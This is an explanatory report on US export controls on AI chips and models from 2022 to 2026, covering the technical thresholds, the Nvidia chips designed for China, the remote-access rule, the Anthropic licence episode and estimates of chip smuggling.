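# AI chip export controls and the proposal to sell only non-agentic accelerators abroad

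## What are AI chips, export controls and AI agents?

AI chip export controls are government rules that limit which foreign buyers can obtain the processors that run artificial intelligence. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips, especially to China, to slow its rivals' military and technical progress. The restrictions depend mostly on how powerful a chip is and who wants to buy it.

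In spring 2025, a writer on an internet forum suggested that foreign states be allowed to keep buying AI chips, but only chips that cannot run autonomous agents. Such a chip, called a *non-agentic accelerator*, would run models that translate text or draw pictures, but not models that can act on their own. Civilians in the buying country would keep most of the benefits of AI, but their armed forces would not have autonomous agents. The proposal consists of a few forum comments, and no government appears to have adopted it. Evaluating it requires some knowledge of what AI chips do, how export law applies to them, and how an AI agent differs from other software, including the software inside a weapon.

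### What an accelerator does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Almost all of the computation is multiplying grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the results. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, does many thousands of these operations at once, while the central processor of an ordinary computer does a few at a time.

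Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, adapted them to AI. In 2017 the firm added circuits called tensor cores. Each first-generation core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock. Later generations take larger matrices. The GPUs' speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has doubled about every 1.43 years. These accelerators are general-purpose, meaning they run any model the owner loads, and the multiplications in a translation program are much like those in a missile-design program.

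Accelerators are used for both training and inference. *Training* sets a model's parameters. A program feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats. For a leading model, this occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Inference* is running the finished model on a new input. One copy of a model may need only one chip or a handful, but a company with millions of users needs many copies. The same hardware can usually do both, so a buyer who says the chips are for inference can later use them for training.

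Raw speed is a poor guide to how well a chip does inference, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 140 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read every parameter out of its memory and do about two operations with each, or 140 billion operations. An accelerator in the class of Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second and can read about 5,000 gigabytes a second from memory. So the calculation takes 0.14 milliseconds and the reading takes 28. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would change almost nothing, whereas doubling the *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, would nearly double the output. (Operators soften the problem by answering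 many users in one pass, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them.)

The imbalance between computing speed and memory has been growing. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size and bandwidth double every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit computing speed doubles in less than half that time. Since 2016, Nvidia has addressed this mainly by using high-bandwidth memory, a more expensive type with a very wide connection to the processor.

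The speed of the links between chips also matters. The 140 gigabytes in the example nearly fill an H200's memory, so any larger model has to be split across several chips, which then pass intermediate results back and forth for every token. In training, thousands of chips have to share their corrections after each step. If the links are slow, even fast chips sit idle until the data arrives. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls. Its rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and requires exporters to report the speed of a chip's links.

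### Why the chips are controllable

Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia leads in design. AMD and Intel have narrowed its performance lead with little effect on the market, Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centres, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its leading chips, along with most of the world's other advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also lists chip-design software, light-sensitive chemicals, etching and deposition tools, and the packaging that joins processor and memory as parts of the supply chain.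 A government with authority over a few of these steps can hold up the finished chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, the scarce physical input through which states could limit who got the bomb. The comparison is useful but overstates how effective the controls can be. ASML has a monopoly on the newest chip-printing machines, which are the best way to make AI chips, but older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light can also make good ones, with more steps and more waste. China already owns several hundred of these older machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, judges that they can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies this year for Huawei to package into accelerators.

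Software is much harder to control than hardware. In the law-journal article *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) points out that anyone can download an open model, and that an important advance in training may fit in a few lines of code, which are easy to steal. She concludes that controls on openly published models are impossible and that controls on hardware bring limited benefits at best. The US government has nonetheless applied most of its AI controls so far to chips and the equipment for making them.

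### How a US export control works

American law treats AI chips as *dual-use* goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of these goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, while the State Department controls exports of fighter jets and missiles under a separate, stricter statute. The previous dual-use statute lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It authorises BIS to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security, and requires officials to weigh the cost to American industry.

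The system centres on the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. Each item on it has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the product and the destination, and applies for a licence if the combination requires one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application alongside Commerce. A reviewing department normally has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and disputes can go through a series of committees as far as the President. A criminal violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

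The effect of a licence requirement depends largely on how officials review applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each sale with no presumption either way, and may still refuse. The review policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved chips of the H200's class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

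A product list cannot cover every harmful sale, so a second set of rules restricts exports based on the buyer and the purpose. *End-use* rules can require a licence for almost any American product, listed or not, if it will be used in, for example, a weapons programme. *End-user* rules can require one for sales to particular customers. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and a separate list of military end users. An exporter is liable for what it had reason to know, even if it did not actually know it.

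These rules are hard to apply to chips because the same accelerator can be used in a hospital or a military laboratory, and it can move from one to the other after the sale. Before 2020, BIS waived licences for some dual-use exports to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, it later tightened this policy. The government checks on goods after delivery, but it has few people to do so. In 2021 the enforcement office had export control officers in seven foreign countries. The proposal for non-agentic accelerators can be read as an attempt to get around this problem by building part of the end-use rule into the chip, so that the rule would stay with the chip after the sale.

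Export rules also sort countries into groups. The most important one here is Country Group D:5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* defines as states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. The State Department decides which countries are on the list, and membership changes with diplomacy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia in February, about three months after the White House announced the end of the embargo there. For AI chips, the grouping affects companies as well as territory. A data centre in a friendly country still faces the stricter treatment if its owner's parent company is headquartered in a D:5 state or in Macau, which the chip rules name separately.

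All this would be of limited use if American law stopped at American goods, since the most advanced chips come out of factories in Taiwan. US rules do cover foreign products that contain more than a small share of American parts, usually 25%. But a chip can have no American parts at all and still owe its existence to American design software and factory tools. The *foreign direct product rule* covers this case. In outline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* ask two questions:

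- Did the item come directly from certain US technology or software, or from a plant where some essential piece of equipment did? Testing equipment counts as essential.
- Is the item going to a destination, a customer or a use that the rule names?

If both answers are yes, the item falls under US export law, and the exporter then has to work out whether this sale needs a licence.

In a prominent early case, BIS extended the rule in 2020 to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. A Taiwanese factory producing a Chinese design for a Chinese customer now needed permission from the US government. Cremean argues that this gives companies in allied countries a reason to avoid American suppliers, so that the United States loses sales and eventually some of its leverage. The United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to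 bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with its own.

### Agents, other AI systems and autonomous weapons

An *AI agent* is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses the next action, working toward a goal with little human supervision. For example, a programming agent might be told to fix a bug. The model outputs a request to read a file, and a surrounding program returns the contents. The model then proposes a change, and the program applies it and runs the tests. If tests fail, the model tries something else, choosing each step as it goes rather than following a sequence written in advance.

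A *non-agentic* system takes an input, returns an output and stops. For example, a translation model turns a French paragraph into English, and the reader decides what to do next. The same language model can translate the paragraph or drive the programming agent. The difference lies largely in the surrounding program, which may run on an ordinary processor. Whether an accelerator could detect that difference is a hard technical question, and the answer matters greatly to the proposal.

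States care about agents partly because agents can do work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that many capable agents together rival a skilled workforce, so a country's power will come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. That would apply to a defence ministry's planners, programmers and intelligence analysts as much as to the civilian economy.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action. Some future autonomous weapons may contain an AI agent, but a weapon does not need one to be autonomous. Suppose a soldier launches a small drone toward an area where enemy vehicles are operating. A camera feeds pictures to an image recogniser, a modest model that runs on an *edge chip* inside the drone. An edge chip is a small, low-power processor built into a device. For each picture, the recogniser returns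 the position of anything that looks like a tank. A fixed steering routine keeps the target in the centre of the frame until the drone hits it. The drone has selected and attacked a target without further human action, so it is an autonomous weapon, even though it contains no AI agent.

The model inside such a weapon labels pictures but makes no plan and chooses no actions. The weapon operates in a loop, as a homing missile or a thermostat does, but it is not an agent in the sense that applies to language models. The technology is not exotic. Cremean notes that fighters in Ukraine have combined inexpensive AI with inexpensive commercial drones, and that developers can retrain software that recognises harmless flying objects to recognise incoming missiles. Conversely, an agent that schedules an army's fuel deliveries or searches an enemy's network for weaknesses may have great military value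 without being a weapon that selects and attacks targets.

This distinction is a problem for any rule that tries to limit military autonomy by forbidding agents. Such a rule would not cover the drone's image recogniser, which takes in a picture and outputs a set of coordinates, and is therefore non-agentic under the definitions above.

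## How has the United States controlled exports of AI chips?

Since 2022, the United States has controlled AI chips by their technical specifications, by who buys them and, most recently, by who rents them. After each of the first two rules, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the new limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then changed what it measured. No US chip rule has tried to separate AI agents from other software.

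### October 2022: computing power and links

The controls began in August 2022, when BIS sent Nvidia a private letter saying it would need a licence to export its two best accelerators, the A100 and the new H100, to China or Russia. Lawyers call this an *is-informed letter*. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without first publishing a rule. The government used the same kind of letter for another Nvidia chip in 2025 and for an AI developer in 2026.

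A general rule followed on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The rule multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, whose links run at 900, and called the result the H800. Both chips kept the originals' full speed at the arithmetic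 that AI uses.

Slower links between chips hamper training, but they matter much less for running a trained model that fits on one chip. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering whichever figure mattered less to its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) says the 2022 rule was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Officials worried about supercomputers that help design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and about AI models that could improve the design and use of those weapons. Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers and buy key chipmaking tools.

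### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test. Its second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, considered only how much computing power a chip has and how densely the chip packs it. The measure of power is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume half the parameters are zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS uses the speed without that shortcut. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

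The measure of density divides this figure by the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only processor dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count toward the area used to calculate density. Without a density limit, a seller could replace one large chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could connect them.

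BIS used the two measures together to define two categories on the Commerce Control List. Category 3A090.a covers the chips of most concern, and 3A090.b covers weaker data-centre chips, some of which exporters could ship after notifying BIS.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
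| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the shortcut, or 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying the lower figure by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Both are more than three times their 3A090.a thresholds. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP and density are the same.

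Nvidia designed the H20 for China after this rule. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die of the same size, a density of 2.9. At 150 trillion operations a second, its TPP would have been 2,400 and 3A090.b would have covered it. A density of 3.2, just above the H20's, would also have put it in that category.

The next table applies both tests to six Nvidia chips, including those released after the 2022 rule. Link speed and memory bandwidth are in gigabytes per second.

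| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | not controlled | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | not controlled | below both |
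| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | controlled | 3A090.a |

The 2023 test covered the A800 and H800 but still allowed Nvidia to give the H20 full-speed links and faster memory than the H100's. This made the H20 better than the H100 for some work. For example, when a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, answers a single user, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes from memory to produce each token. That takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 about 17.5. The H20 does arithmetic almost seven times slower, but the arithmetic for this task takes either chip less than half a millisecond. The H100 remained much faster for training and for serving many users in one pass.

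The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries of concern, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It set a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries outside the arms-embargo group, and a presumption of denial for the embargoed states, Macau, and companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. BIS again justified the controls on military grounds, writing that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS also invited industry to propose technical ways of limiting what exported chips could do. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory itself to the control list.

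### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Close allies had broad exceptions, and most other countries had a cap on quantity. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The aim was to let trusted buyers have AI chips while stopping adversaries from getting large quantities of them, or the strongest closed models, through third countries.

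The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. The administration said the rule had stifled American innovation.

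The announcement did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, however, and its text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had folded the older country-by-country requirements into its worldwide one, so if nobody was enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters had to guess how much of the older system still applied. The law firm memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a lack of clarity from May 2025 onward about which of the rule's restatements of earlier guidance remained valid.

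The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed one part of the confusion on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed state or Macau, wherever that company is located. According to BIS, this requirement dated from November 2023, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a licence since then. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that legitimate data centres could keep using and servicing their chips until BIS told them otherwise.

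The administration also drafted its own rule that would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide, but the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026. The Diffusion Rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

### The H20: blocked, then reopened

In April 2025, while the Diffusion Rule was still awaiting its compliance date, the government stopped sales of the H20 to China by telling Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 test had not included these measures. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

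The block lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the resumed sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This national security reasoning was very different from the reasoning behind the block, although the chip had not changed. Chinese authorities then discouraged their companies from buying the H20.

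### January 2026: conditions for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. BIS turned the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

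The ceilings on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth closely fit existing products. The Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall below them. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

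A chip below the ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies a long list of facts about the sale:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of it, and the factories that make the chips will not divert capacity from those customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of the total shipped for use in the United States.
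- No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter can list the remote users from China, Russia and six other named places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it will not pass on models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory will test every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

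BIS measures the 50% cap in TPP, but this is the same as counting units because each product has its own cap. BIS counts shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users by then, up to 500,000 could go to China. The H200 had been on sale for more than a year, so its cap started above zero.

The laboratory, which must have no financial stake in the sale, may test a sample from each batch. It checks the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the licence application. It does not test what software the chip will run. After the chips arrive, enforcing the ban on military use depends on the buyer's screening and on what BIS can find out.

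BIS said it made the change to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capability and chip supply from exceeding those of the United States. The easier review applies only to users located in China or Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial.

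The government's share of the proceeds came from a separate measure, a 25% tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 on a narrow class of imported advanced chips, including the H200. Chips that American data centres will use are exempt. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip could ordinarily go straight to China without passing through US customs. But the January export rule covers only exports from the United States and requires testing on US customs territory. A chip for China therefore enters the United States first, and Nvidia owes the tariff at that point. This route matters legally because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

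In late February 2026, Nvidia reported that the U.S. government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them into the country.

### November 2026: renting chips abroad

All of these rules concerned the shipment of chips. A Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in another country's data centre, because BIS had long held that remote use of a computer is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an attempt to close that gap. (BIS writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence", because an executive order told it to.)

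News reports gave different dates for the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, when the *Federal Register* published it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced it in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately, but BIS tied the effective date to publication.

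Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A week earlier, according to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

The new control still applies to the chip, but renting out its computing power triggers it. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has its ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed state or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even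 if it had no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer over connected buildings. The rule appears to allow a customer to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That arrangement would work poorly for training a large model, but inference is easier to divide.

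BIS exempted one type of software from the licence requirement, *commercial recommender systems*, which choose which products or posts to show a customer. BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. This is the nearest that any US chip rule has come to the idea of a non-agentic accelerator, because it permits a harmless use of a chip while restricting others. But the chip itself does not enforce the restriction, so a data centre that rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese online retailer has to confirm, and keep checking, that the retailer is using them for recommendations.

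Much of the rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed states or Macau. BIS also tightened an earlier rule for factories, under which an advanced processor counts as a controlled AI chip until someone shows otherwise. Designers based in the countries where AI chips need a licence, or with owners there, now have fewer ways to show that their processors are not controlled AI chips.

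The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

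The stated purpose was to stop foreign companies from using American computing power to train and run models that support military and intelligence work. BIS's examples of this work were cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, disinformation, and the development of more effective conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It called the control a logical extension of the existing limits on Chinese-owned companies, since a company barred from buying a chip could otherwise rent the same computing power.

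Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster also says that some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements are contestable, so the dispute over what was lawful before November 2026 may continue. The rule was still the most recent one on chips in early December 2026.

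### June 2026: controlling the model itself

Five months before the remote-access rule, the government had briefly controlled AI models directly. On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The letter required the company to get a licence to export its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

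The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the American customers the letter did not cover.

The stated security ground was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter appears to have been prompted by a more specific concern, that researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised the concern and that, in the administration's view, Anthropic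 had not responded seriously. Anthropic disputed the danger. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too.

The licence requirement was much broader than the stated reason for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, and the law firm found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

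Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June he lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for their and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

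The episode did not settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter on similar grounds.

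Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the letter. Under the export regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. A user who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The government's best reply is that *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, can transfer some of that model's abilities without its weights. However, engineers can also work backward, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

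BIS avoided this question in November with a rule that attached its licence requirement to the chips in the data centre. The rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's category for closed model weights, which had stayed on the control list, unenforced, since January 2025. To control a model again, the government would have to send another letter or write a new category.

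## Have the controls kept computing power from China?

The controls have only partly kept computing power from China. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into the country, and Chinese companies have probably rented even more computing power abroad. But China still has only about a tenth of the world's AI chips, measured by computing power, and its own chipmakers produce a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Its best models match American ones released a few months earlier.

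How many chips reach China, how much computing power Chinese companies can use, and how good their models are should be judged separately. A Chinese company can get computing power by renting chips in Malaysia without importing any, and a clever developer can train a good model on relatively few chips. People arguing about the controls tend to conflate these facts and treat a large smuggling case or a good Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed.

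### How many restricted chips have reached China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is an extrapolation from news reports, court filings or customs data. Later estimates build in particular on a figure of 140,000 chips in 2024, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That figure is the median of a distribution that runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

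Grunewald and Fist reached their estimate largely by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers of banned chips by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses this method, with 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which give a total of roughly 120,000 chips. The total therefore depends mostly on how many chips a typical seller sells, and the plausible figures for that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

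There is much better evidence that banned chips are smuggled into China than there is of how many. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips or servers on Chinese websites, though some were probably fake. In one case, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went on to China.

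Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, extended the count to the end of 2025. It measures chips in *H100-equivalents*, meaning a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers approached the total from two directions:

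- **Chips leaving legitimate channels.** Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators notice 80% of smuggling, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they notice 10%, it is ten times. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%. After discounts for doubtful cases, this method gives about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** The count of sellers and their sales gives about 700,000.

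The agreement between the two results is mildly reassuring, but they rely on some of the same cases. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions, and the allegations against both are unproven.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling servers to China. They allege that people at the company sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on. The reported buyer was a little-known firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the firm's servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

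The case against Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose imports had worried the Treasury, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it checked in late 2025. Epoch AI counted the missing chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, as possibly smuggled. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the amount of smuggling publicly alleged falls by well over a third. But two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments that Chinese companies used to move about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of those may be among the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find.

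The smuggling that investigators have documented in detail is far smaller. A plea deal in one American case covers about 1,800 H100s. Using a limited set of government records, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth a total of about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has published the highest recent figure for restricted chips in China. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up there, not counting the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated the figure in *No Red Flags* on 4 December and showed some of the data behind it.

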